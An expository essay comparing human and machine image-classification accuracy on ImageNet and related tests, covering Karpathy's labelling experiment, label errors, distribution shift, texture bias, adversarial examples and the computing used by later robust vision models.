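*What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* (Karpathy, 2014) describes how Karpathy first considered using online workers and paid students, then organised a labelling session for the experts in his laboratory. He used predictions from GoogLeNet, the winning classifier of 2014, to cut the list of categories from 1,000 to about 100, but people still overlooked categories, and their error rates reached 13% to 15%. In the end he practised on 500 pictures and did the labelling himself, at about one picture a minute.

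The annotator's screen showed a picture next to the full list of categories, each with 13 example pictures from the training set. Russakovsky and colleagues, who published the experiment, placed similar categories close together and made the list searchable. He recognised many pictures quickly, but identifying a breed of dog or a species of monkey could take several minutes.

A person can make mistakes on ImageNet, even though people made the labels, because the labelers had an easier task. They saw pictures that a search for "Border terrier", for example, had returned, and said whether each one showed a Border terrier. Karpathy had to find the right label among a thousand.

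In 2014 a practised person, Karpathy, beat the best classifier, GoogLeNet, whose error on the same 1,500 pictures was 6.8%. Russakovsky and colleagues put the probability of a human lead that large arising by chance at 2.2%. Their test treats the two scores as if they came from different pictures, which understates the evidence that the human did better. GoogLeNet alone failed on 72 pictures and Karpathy alone on 46, and a paired test on those counts lowers the probability to about 1%.

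A second annotator, who practised on only 100 pictures, did much worse, with an error rate of 12.0% on 258 test pictures, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Nearly half of the annotator's mistakes came from not noticing that the right category was on the list.

People with no practice do even worse. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the research group AI Impacts had five people try Karpathy's interface. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%. The participants were not a random sample, and each decided how long to keep trying.

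Karpathy likewise wrote in February 2015, after the first programs had passed his score, that "Human accuracy is not a point." It depends on a person's effort and expertise. He guessed that a group of very dedicated experts, pooling their answers, might reach 3% error, and his optimistic lower limit was about 2%.

| Human standard | Top-5 error | A contest winner that scored lower |
|---|---|---|
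| Untrained people, median of five | 19% | 2012 (16.4%) |
| Second annotator, after 100 practice pictures | 12.0% | 2013 (11.7%) |
| Karpathy, after 500 practice pictures | 5.1% | 2015 (3.57%) |
| Karpathy's guess for a group of experts | about 3% | 2017 (2.25%) |

Machines reached parity as early as 2012 or as late as 2017, depending on the human standard used. The 2017 date comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision*, which adds that the organisers then retired the classification contest.

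### What each side got wrong

Russakovsky and colleagues went through the mistakes on the 1,500 pictures and sorted most of them by cause. Karpathy made 76 and GoogLeNet 102.

| Cause | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Similar breeds or species | 28 | 7 |
| Didn't know the category was on the list | 18 | not applicable |
| Too few example pictures | 4 | not applicable |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 | 24 |
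| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photo filter that changes colour or contrast | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other likeness | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong official label | about 5 | about 5 |

Two thirds of Karpathy's mistakes, 50 of the 76, came from not knowing the categories well enough. They were failures of knowledge more than of sight, such as seeing a dog clearly but not knowing its breed. Without these 50 mistakes, his error would have been 1.7%, a little below the limit he later suggested.

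GoogLeNet had more trouble recognizing small objects. It missed sunglasses on a standing person and an ant on the stem of a flower, while Karpathy made no mistakes of this kind. People can use the rest of the scene to identify a few barely visible feathers in someone's hand.

The two totals therefore depend on the mix of pictures. More than a tenth of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds, which puts people at a disadvantage. If the organisers had chosen more household objects and fewer dog breeds, the totals for the same person and program would have been further apart.

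The two annotators also made different mistakes from each other. Of the 204 pictures they both labeled, both failed on only five, or 2.4%, compared with an error of 4.9% for GoogLeNet. Russakovsky and colleagues call the 2.4% an "optimistic" human score. I think it is too optimistic, because it allows ten answers per picture instead of five.

### The scores of 2015

The Microsoft program of February 2015 reached 4.94%. Later that month, a Google team reported 4.82% in *Batch Normalization* (2015). It also averaged six networks and also compared its result with Karpathy's. Baidu's *Deep Image* (2015) lists a result of 4.58% from May, but the contest's organisers later objected that the company had used the test server more often than the rules allowed. ResNet's 3.57% followed in December. Two months later, *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning*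 (2016) reported 3.08% for four networks combined, almost exactly Karpathy's guess for a group of experts.

The Microsoft paper has "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in its title, but Kaiming He and colleagues write in it that the result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general". They add that machines still make obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognize easily. Their program made no errors in 113 of the 1,000 categories, but it failed on 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants.

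Jian Sun, one of the four researchers, gave a simpler example in Richard Eckel's announcement for Microsoft, *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*. Sun said that computers still sometimes have trouble telling a sheep from a cow, which people do easily, but are better than people at telling one breed of sheep from another.

### How large a gap can 1,500 pictures detect?

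Karpathy's score would have been slightly different on another 1,500 pictures. The usual formula gives the size of that uncertainty:

standard error = √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) ≈ 0.57 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for the human error rate extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 4.0% to 6.2%. The Microsoft score comes from 100,000 pictures, so its standard error is only about 0.07 percentage points and hardly matters here.

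The gap between 5.1% and 4.94% is 0.16 points, or two or three pictures out of 1,500. That is less than a third of a standard error. To show that a gap this small was real, Karpathy would have had to label about 70,000 pictures, which would have taken more than 1,100 hours at one a minute.

A program needed an error below about 4.0% to beat the human annotator convincingly. The Microsoft, Google and Baidu errors were all above that, as was the 4.49% of a single ResNet-152, so the February result was a tie. The six ResNets together, in December, were the first of these systems to get below 4.0%, with an error of 3.57%.

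This calculation accounts only for chance in which images he labeled. It leaves out differences between people, which the second annotator's 12.0% error rate suggests are far larger.

### Five trained people against the machines of 2020

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with more people and a better scoring method. They objected to the top-5 rule because five guesses can make hard distinctions trivial. For example, ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can guarantee a match by listing all five.

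Under their alternative, multi-label accuracy, a classifier gives one answer per picture, and any label that fits counts as correct. To find out which labels fit, three of the researchers spent three months reviewing the more than 180,000 distinct predictions that 72 classifiers had made on about 40,000 pictures. They found that 18% of the pictures from the original collection had more than one correct label.

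Five of the study's authors then trained for the test. They practised on groups of similar animals, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a judge of dog competitions. While labelling, they could look at 100 example pictures per category, compared with 13 for Karpathy. Each labelled 2,000 pictures over four weeks, which typically took 36 hours.

Half of these pictures came from the original ImageNet validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that another team collected by following the original procedure as closely as it could. The table gives multi-label accuracy in percent for all pictures and for the 590 categories of inanimate objects.

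| | ImageNet, all | ImageNetV2, all | ImageNet, objects | ImageNetV2, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Best model tested | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |

Of the five labellers, person A scored lowest on the original pictures and person E highest. Shankar and colleagues conclude that only the latest models of 2020 matched their best labeller. Even that slightly overstates the models' performance, since person E did better than the best model in a paired test on the original pictures (p = 0.037). That model had also trained on a billion pictures from Instagram, nearly a thousand times as many as the 2015 networks had.

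All five people scored 3 to 9 percentage points above the level that classifiers had reached in early 2015. Their scores imply that this level was about 88%, which fits the Microsoft team's figures. The team's best single network, model C, had a top-1 accuracy of 78.4%. The classifiers in the study typically gained 8.9 points when any valid label counted as correct, so model C would have scored about 87%, and the six networks together presumably a little more.

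The people did even better on objects. Person A scored below the best model overall but two points above it on objects. Most of the human mistakes were on pictures of animals. Of the ten pictures that all five people got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. Of the 27 pictures that all 72 classifiers got wrong, 19 showed objects, such as a cup or a nail.

On the newer pictures, every person scored within about one point of their accuracy on the original set, while the classifiers lost 5 to 8 points. The two sets look much alike, so some of the classifiers' accuracy was evidently specific to the original set, even after training on far more data.

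This study's results could be biased because the five labellers had reason to doubt the claim they were testing and also reviewed which answers counted as correct. They hid their own answers during that review and mixed in predictions from the classifiers, which reduces the risk of favouring themselves. Three of them had seen the test pictures before, though not for at least six months. The other two had not seen them, and both scored higher than the best model.

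The labellers' long preparation is a more serious issue. It puts them at the high-effort end of Karpathy's curve, and ordinary people would have done much worse on the animals. But preparation explains less of the labellers' lead on easy pictures. On the roughly three quarters of the original pictures that typically took them a minute or less, they scored between 97.6% and 99.5%, compared with 96.2% for the best model and 86.8% for ResNet-50.

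### How good are the labels?

The 2015 comparison scored both sides on how well they matched ImageNet's official labels, many of which are wrong or incomplete. Russakovsky and colleagues found only about five wrong labels in the 1,500 pictures, or 0.3%, but they were checking the mistakes made by Karpathy and GoogLeNet, so they would not have noticed a wrong label that both had matched.

Later checks found many more wrong labels. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, had workers judge several possible labels for a picture side by side, because a wrong label can look right until a better one appears next to it. For example, a "quill" turned out to be a feather boa, and a "passenger car" a school bus. The official labels were right only 90% of the time when scored against the new ones. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes a similar exercise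 with 10,000 pictures.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and most thorough check of ImageNet's labels. Seven trained annotators reviewed all 50,000 validation pictures, with suggestions from AI models. They judged about 12% of the official labels incorrect, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the pictures had more than one valid label. The annotators also revised some category definitions, so part of the 12% depends on how they defined the categories.

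If the official label is also wrong for 12% of the test pictures, ResNet's five answers must have included a wrong official label on at least 8% of the pictures, because they missed the official label on only 3.57%. Many of these labels are probably near misses, such as one desert viper for another, which five guesses can easily cover. By the same reasoning, Karpathy's answers included a wrong official label on at least 7% of the pictures.

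A classifier also learns from training which label the collection tends to use when several would be correct. Most ImageNet pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. According to Beyer and colleagues, a program that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official one in 30% of these pictures. VGG-16 matched it in 60%. A person with 13 example pictures has little chance to learn these tendencies. The top-5 rule reduces the classifier's advantage, because five answers can cover most of the objects on a desk.

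Volkov and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. EVA-02, the strongest ImageNet-trained classifier they tested, gave the valid label for 36% of pictures whose only valid label differs from the official one. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 did so for 46%, although it was much less accurate on the whole collection.

Bad labels account for only some of the machines' remaining mistakes, however. Scored against Beyer and colleagues' labels, ResNet-152's accuracy on its first answer rises from 78.2% to 84.8%, so roughly two thirds of its apparent errors were real. Label errors make up a larger share of the apparent mistakes of better models. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large Google classifier made on about 20,000 pictures. They decided that 44% were not clear mistakes. One was "bagel" for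 an unbaked bagel officially labelled "dough". But they rated about 40% of the other 378 as major, meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong.

Bad labels did not create the tie of February 2015 by raising only the human error rate. Without the mistakes that Russakovsky and colleagues attributed to wrong labels or to images with several objects, Karpathy's error would fall from 5.1% to 3.9%, and GoogLeNet's would fall further, from 6.8% to 4.9%. Better-prepared people and a rule that allows only one answer do change how the networks of 2015 rank against people.

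### What the 2015 number supports

The February 2015 result is good evidence only that, with five answers per picture, the Microsoft program matched ImageNet's official labels about as often as one practised person did. By December, ResNet was clearly ahead of that person on the same test.

The claim of parity is poor evidence that either program recognised objects as well as people do. When only one answer was allowed per picture and any valid label counted as correct, classifiers of that period were wrong on about 12% of pictures, compared with 3% to 8% for the five trained people. The 7 × 10¹² FLOP that the February program used per picture is therefore the computing needed to tie with Karpathy under the contest's rules. EfficientNet-B2's score has the same limits, so its low operation count does not show that human-level recognition takes little computing.

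## How did the same classifiers fail outside the benchmark?

Nearly all the scores so far come from photographs that the ImageNet organisers collected along with the training set. The same networks did worse on other pictures, losing 11 to 13 percentage points on a careful recreation of the benchmark and 40 to 45 points on household objects photographed in unusual positions. These networks, which date from 2012 to 2015 or are close successors, were trained on ImageNet alone. Some later models do much better on the same tests.

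Researchers call any difference between a model's training pictures and its test pictures a distribution shift.

### A second copy of the test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to make the shift as small as possible. They built ImageNetV2, the newer collection on which the five trained people in the 2020 study scored within about a point of their usual accuracy. For it, they searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from the same years as the originals, had online workers check them using nearly the same instructions as before, and kept 10,000.

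| Network | Top-1 accuracy, original (%) | Top-1 accuracy, new (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |

Chance explains only about one point either way. A likelier suspect was overuse of the old test pictures, since researchers had tuned their designs on the same 50,000 for years. In that case the later networks should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. They gained slightly more, and the ranking hardly changed. Across all the models tested,

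new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Recht and colleagues think the new pictures are a little harder, and they traced the difficulty to the way workers chose them. At least ten workers saw each picture in a grid of 48 and clicked on those that showed the category in question. On average, 71% of workers selected an original ImageNet picture. When the team matched that figure closely, at 73%, the networks scored 11.8 points lower on average than on the original set. When it kept only the pictures workers selected most often, averaging 93%, the networks scored 2.1 points higher than on the original set, although the labels were correct in both versions.

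The same choice moved top-5 accuracy by 10 points. The human and machine scores in the February 2015 tie differed by only 0.16 points, so a slightly different rule for picking photographs could have changed the machine's score by many times that amount.

A simple model shows how the drop might arise. Suppose that the difficulty of the pictures follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that each network has a skill s. Then

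accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. Working backwards from the table, the new pictures shift the quantity in brackets by 0.31 for AlexNet and by 0.34 to 0.35 for the other two. On this model ResNet-152 coped with the change no better than AlexNet did, although it lost fewer points. Recht and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration, and they could not say what makes the new pictures harder. Their candidates include small objects, photo filters and odd poses.

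### Household objects in odd positions

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tested odd poses directly. People who post photographs online tend to show objects the right way up and in their usual places. Barbu's team instead paid nearly 6,000 online workers to photograph objects at home, randomly assigning each photograph one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, so a chair might be photographed on its side in a bathroom. The worker's phone displayed a box turning into the required position, and the worker lined the object up with it.

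The team threw out about half of the 95,824 pictures, often because the worker had photographed a screen. The remaining 50,000 show 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. On those 113, AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and three later networks scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on the same categories in ImageNet. ResNet-152's first answer was right for 29% of the pictures. It recognised 60% to 80% of the plungers, safety pins and drills but fewer than 5% of the plates, pitchers and French presses.

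To find out why, Barbu and colleagues compared the best and worst conditions for each kind of object. Accuracy differed by about 15 points between rooms, 15 between camera angles and 20 between rotations. The team ranked the conditions separately for each object before averaging, which produces a gap even by chance, so these differences are weaker evidence than they seem. Each object has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. At 29% accuracy, the standard error for 40 pictures is about 7 points, so the best and worst of four equally easy rooms would typically differ by 10 to 15 points. The overall drop in accuracy does not depend on this ranking, but the share due to backgrounds is uncertain.

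Retraining on ObjectNet pictures only partly fixed the problem. Retraining ResNet-152's last layer on eight ObjectNet pictures per category raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%, and using 64 per category raised it to 50%. On other image collections, retraining on eight pictures per category typically adds about 37 percentage points.

In a preliminary test, seven people named the objects in these scenes with about 95% accuracy. They had to say which objects were present, which is slightly different from giving one label from a fixed list.

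*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) objects that the experiment ran classifiers on cluttered scenes, although they are designed to label a single object. In response, Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, cropped the pictures to the object, which recovered only about 10% to 15% of the loss. The objection would be limited in any case, because the ImageNet scores also come from whole photographs, many of which contain several objects. Borji also found that many ObjectNet pictures are hard for people.

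### Noise, blur and weather

Another way to shift the pictures is to damage them. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of damage to the ImageNet validation pictures, at five strengths each. The kinds include camera noise, motion blur, fog, snow and heavy JPEG compression. For each kind, they measured a network's error relative to AlexNet's:

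corruption error = 100 × (network's error summed over the five strengths) / (AlexNet's error summed over the same five)

Averaged over all 15 kinds of damage, VGG-19 made 88.9% as many errors as AlexNet, and ResNet-50 made 76.7% as many. On clean pictures, ResNet-50 made about 55% as many errors as AlexNet.

The paper also gives a version of the score that counts only the errors added by the damage, and there ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. The two scores are enough for a rough estimate of the actual error rates. If A is AlexNet's average error on damaged pictures and R is ResNet-50's, and their clean errors are 43.5% and 23.9%, then

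R ≈ 0.767 × A

R − 23.9 ≈ 1.05 × (A − 43.5)

which gives about 77% for AlexNet and 59% for ResNet-50. Damage added roughly 34 points of error in the network of 2012 and 35 in the network of 2015.

Small changes to a picture also made the networks' predictions unstable. Hendrycks and Dietterich made sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture gradually changes. When the object slowly changed size, the top prediction of ResNet-18, a small version of ResNet, changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time, or four to five times in 30 frames.

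Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that "our 'superhuman' classifiers are decidedly subhuman". Supporting that conclusion requires measurements of how well people classify damaged pictures, and a group at the University of Tübingen had made some.

### People and networks on the same distorted pictures

In Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, people and networks sorted the same kinds of distorted picture into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and bottle, so people didn't need to know dog breeds. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a patch of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on a category. The noise limits further processing of the picture through the brain's feedback connections, which the networks lack. For the networks, the researchers added up the scores of all the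 ImageNet labels in each category.

The researchers tested people and three networks (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet) on pictures distorted in twelve ways. People and networks did about equally well on the two distortions that changed only the colours. People did better on the other ten, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise, blur and rotation. Each experiment had three to six participants, but most participants classified more than a thousand pictures.

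*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), an earlier report on part of the same work, gives exact figures for noise. The pictures were grey and low in contrast before any noise was added. The noise changed each pixel's brightness at random by up to a tenth of the full range.

| | Accuracy without noise (%) | Accuracy with mild noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
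| People | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9 | 44.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7 | 34.0 |
| AlexNet | 70.0 | 19.3 |

Without noise, VGG-16 beat the people by nine points. The networks also did better than people on undistorted colour pictures, partly because the viewing time was short and partly because the test pictures came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already trained on them. Both conditions favoured the networks, but people still did far better once there was noise.

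The networks also made different mistakes from people. As the noise grew, people kept using all 16 categories, while each network came to use mainly one or two. At a stronger noise level, AlexNet classified 92% of the pictures as "bottle", and VGG-16 classified 62.5% as "dog".

People may have done better just because they have had a lifetime of practice looking through fog and rain. The Tübingen group tested this by training new copies of ResNet-50 on distorted pictures. Each copy beat people on the distortion it had trained on, but the skill rarely carried over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on the noise in the table, although the two look much alike to a person. Even a network trained on eight kinds of picture at once scored only 11% to 14% on a kind of noise it had not seen, compared with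 more than 70% for a network trained on that noise.

People could recognise distorted objects without such training. One distortion, a kind of eidolon, scrambles a picture's overall structure but keeps its local structure, and people are very unlikely to have had much practice with it. At medium strength, people recognised 75.3% of the objects and the three networks averaged 38.3%, so practice with that distortion can't explain the human lead.

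### Shape against texture

The best-known of these experiments tested whether the networks relied on shape or texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used a program that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images in which the two conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used only objects and textures that all four networks had recognised correctly. Ten people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each and chose among the same 16 categories as the networks. The table counts only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

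| | Chose the shape (%) | Chose the texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

ResNet-50 classifies the example image as an Indian elephant, though most people see a cat. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 were more accurate on ImageNet than AlexNet but relied more on texture, so a better ImageNet score did not mean more human-like recognition.

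The training pictures were the main cause. The researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. It chose the shape 81% of the time. It was also less affected by most of the distortions in the earlier experiments, except blur, without having trained on any of them. Its layers and the amount of computing it did per picture were unchanged.

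Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. They argue that forcing a choice between conflicting cues makes the results hard to interpret, so they weakened shape, texture and colour separately and measured how much accuracy fell. By this test, convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape (the shapes of small parts).

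The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. The "textures" in the earlier study included pictures of many bottles side by side, which contain plenty of local shape. Both results are consistent with a network that recognises small patches but makes too little use of how they fit together. The studies differ on whether "texture" is the right word for what the patches contain.

### Learning whatever predicts the label

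ImageNet can largely be solved from small patches. BagNets, which are based on ResNet-50, evaluate small squares of a picture separately and then add up the evidence. Geirhos and colleagues report a top-5 accuracy of 80.3% for a BagNet using squares of 17 by 17 pixels, the same as AlexNet's on a single crop, and 70% for one using squares of 9 by 9 pixels. A program can therefore match AlexNet's score without any information about an object's overall shape.

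Geirhos and colleagues suggest that standard networks take this kind of "shortcut". Training adjusts the weights to lower the error on the training pictures, and any cue that predicts the label can lower it. If elephant skin appears only on elephants, the network gains little by also learning an elephant's outline. The test pictures come from the same source, so the cue works on them too. The problem appears only on pictures where the cue no longer predicts the label.

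*AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a system that classified photographs of skin tumours successfully, partly by detecting whether there was a ruler in the picture. Photographs of harmless tumours were less likely to include one.

The shortcut explanation fits ObjectNet well, since Barbu's team deliberately broke the usual links between objects, rooms and poses. It also fits much of the damage from noise, because noise changes fine detail more than outlines. It fits ImageNetV2 less well, because those pictures came from the same website as ImageNet's through almost the same procedure, so most shortcuts should have kept working.

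People use context too, so using such cues isn't a mistake in itself. But people can usually still recognise an object when one familiar cue is missing or misleading.

### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that, for any given picture, they could make a network give a wrong label of their choice with a change too small for people to notice. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples. In a well-known later case, a network labelled a picture of a panda as a gibbon after each pixel changed by less than one brightness step out of 255.

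The method is training in reverse. Training keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the score of the wrong label. In one common version, the attacker looks for the altered picture X′ that minimises

−log P(wrong label | X′), with no pixel of X′ differing from the original by more than ε

where P is the network's score for that label and ε is the largest change allowed.

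Adversarial examples measure the worst case, since random changes of the same size do much less harm, while the tests with fog and blur measure something closer to the average. Ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain an adversarial pattern by accident. But a pattern made for one network often causes errors in other networks with different designs or training pictures, which suggests that the networks learned some of the same cues.

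Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, asked whether people are vulnerable too. They gave ten networks a first stage that blurred the picture towards the edges, as the eye does, and made patterns that fooled all ten at once. They showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

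Any added pattern makes a picture harder to see, so Elsayed's team included a control in which they flipped the pattern upside down before adding it. In another condition, neither label was correct. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane, altered to make networks answer "dog", and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". If the pattern only made the picture less clear, it would not favour either answer. The team found that the adversarial patterns influenced people's choices.

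This weakens the claim that only machines can be fooled in this way, but the people were swayed by visible patterns in images they saw only briefly, whereas networks fail on changes that people can't see. The patterns shown to people altered pixels by 32 brightness steps out of 255, or 40 when neither label was correct. That is more than 30 times the change that made a network label a panda a gibbon. Elsayed and colleagues chose the size so that a person with unlimited time would still give the original label.

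### Were the comparisons fair?

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues that many comparisons of humans and machines test the two under different conditions. He distinguishes what a system knows from what it manages to show in a particular test. Babies, for example, stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect things to fall, and that they drop toys because they can't control their hands, not because they don't understand gravity. Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits and adapting the task to each.

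Some conditions put the networks at a disadvantage. They receive the whole picture in equal detail, while human vision is blurred away from the centre, so a network may react to fine detail that never reaches a person's brain. Networks also have to choose a label from a fixed list, which can make them seem more confused than a person who can answer freely. Firestone mentions an umbrella with a honeycomb pattern that a network labelled "chainlink fence", where a person could say "an umbrella that looks like a fence".

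*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* adds that critics often compare machines with an inflated idea of human ability. The Tübingen experiments avoid this by testing people, who recognised only four fifths of the greyscale pictures even without noise.

Those experiments also meet most of Firestone's conditions. People saw each picture briefly and chose from a fixed list, the categories were familiar, and the networks had trained on the test pictures. The networks' weakness with noise and other unfamiliar distortions is therefore the best-supported failure. The drop in scores on ImageNetV2 is also well supported, because people and networks are each compared with their own scores on the original pictures, so the two don't need to be tested under equal conditions.

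The ObjectNet comparison is less controlled, because its seven human participants had no time limit and weren't given the networks' exact task. But the gap between 95% and 29% is too large for the wording of the question or the clutter in the pictures to explain most of it. The texture experiment supports a narrower conclusion. A cat with elephant skin has no correct label, and the participants were told so, so the result is evidence that people and networks classify images differently but doesn't measure how many errors they make.

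Firestone's argument could also apply to computing, since a brain may do more of it than a network in the same test. By the retina-based estimates, a human visual system performs 2 × 10¹⁰ to 2 × 10¹² operations in 200 milliseconds. One pass through ResNet-152 takes 2.3 × 10¹⁰, so people may have had between about the same amount and 90 times as much. But ResNet-50, which needs only a third as much computing as ResNet-152, beat people on each distortion after training on it. It lacked the ability to handle distortions it had never seen.

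## Did later vision models become robust, and was it computing that made them so?

By 2021 the best vision models recognised distorted pictures better than people who saw them only briefly. Most of the improvement came from better training data, which doesn't change how much computing a trained network uses. Larger networks also helped, but one of the models that came close to human accuracy uses hardly more computing per picture than ResNet-50.

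If robustness had required a hundred times more computing per picture, the computing used by the classifiers of 2015 would be a serious underestimate of what human-level vision needs. The evidence suggests a much smaller factor for distorted pictures, but it is more limited for objects in odd positions and doesn't cover adversarial examples.

### The distortion tests on newer models

For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), the Tübingen group tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. Twelve sets reused the group's 2018 distortions, such as noise, blur and rotation. The other five contained sketches, outlines, silhouettes, repainted photographs and the images that combine one object's shape with another's texture. People again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories.

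The accuracy figures below are averages over the 17 sets, excluding undistorted pictures and those so distorted that people got fewer than 20% right.

| Network | Training pictures | FLOP per picture | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 43.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 7.7 × 10⁹ | 55.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 1.3 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ | 58.4 |
| ResNet-50 (BiT-M) | 14 million | 7.7 × 10⁹ | 65.4 |
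| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million | 7.7 × 10⁹ | 67.7 |
| ResNet-50, four times as wide (SimCLR) | 1.3 million | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 67.7 |
| ResNet-152, four times as wide (BiT-M) | 14 million | 3.6 × 10¹¹ | 68.8 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 400 million | 8.8 × 10⁹ | 70.8 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 73.3 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 3.4 × 10¹¹ | 82.9 |

The human average was close to CLIP's score and below ViT-L's. Noisy Student beat people by a wide margin. Participants saw each image only briefly, though, and Geirhos and colleagues note that people might do better with more time.

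The computing figures for the newer networks follow from their sizes. CLIP and ViT-L are vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and use attention layers to relate the patches to one another. Apart from the attention step itself, each layer does about 12 × width² multiply-adds per patch, where the width is the number of values that describe a patch. This version of CLIP has 12 layers and a width of 768. It cuts the picture into 49 patches and adds one extra position to collect the result:

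50 × 12 × 12 × 768² ≈ 4.2 billion multiply-adds

Attention and the first step, which turns pixels into patch descriptions, bring the total to about 4.4 billion, or 8.8 × 10⁹ FLOP. Making a ResNet four times as wide multiplies its computing by about 16. Noisy Student uses an enlarged EfficientNet with 5.3 times as many layers as EfficientNet-B0, 4.3 times as many channels and a 475-pixel input. B0 needs 0.39 billion multiply-adds, so the larger network needs

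0.39 × 5.3 × 4.3² × (475/224)² ≈ 172 billion multiply-adds

### More data or more computing?

The three ResNet-50s trained on labelled pictures best isolate the effect of training data, because they all need about the same computing. Increasing the training set from 1.3 million to 14 million pictures raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, and increasing it to 940 million added another 2.3. A network designed in 2015 could therefore become much more robust without more computing per picture.

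One test of the effect of computing is the BiT-M family, six ResNets of different sizes all trained on 14 million pictures. The largest needs about 47 times as much computing as the smallest but scores only 3.4 points higher, and it scores slightly below a version half as wide. Among the networks trained on ImageNet alone, ResNet-152 uses three times as much computing as ResNet-50 and scores 2.5 points higher. VGG-16 uses four times as much as ResNet-50 but scores about three points lower.

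SimCLR gives the best evidence that computing matters. It learns from ImageNet without labels, by recognising when two altered pictures come from the same original. A SimCLR network the size of ResNet-50 scored 59.6%. One four times as wide, which used 16 times the computing, scored 67.7%, the same as the ResNet-50 trained on 940 million pictures, 700 times as many as SimCLR used.

SimCLR networks were also more robust than an ordinary ResNet-50 of the same size. Geirhos and colleagues traced this to the way SimCLR alters its training pictures, since networks trained with labels were just as robust when their training pictures were altered in the same way. So part of SimCLR's improvement also came from its training data.

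ViT-L, a vision transformer that the study lists as trained on ImageNet alone, scored 70.6%, well above any ordinary ResNet trained on the same data. Training on the 14 million pictures added only 2.7 points. ViT-L needs 16 times as much computing as ResNet-50, but it also has a different design, so the comparison can't show whether computing or design explains the higher score.

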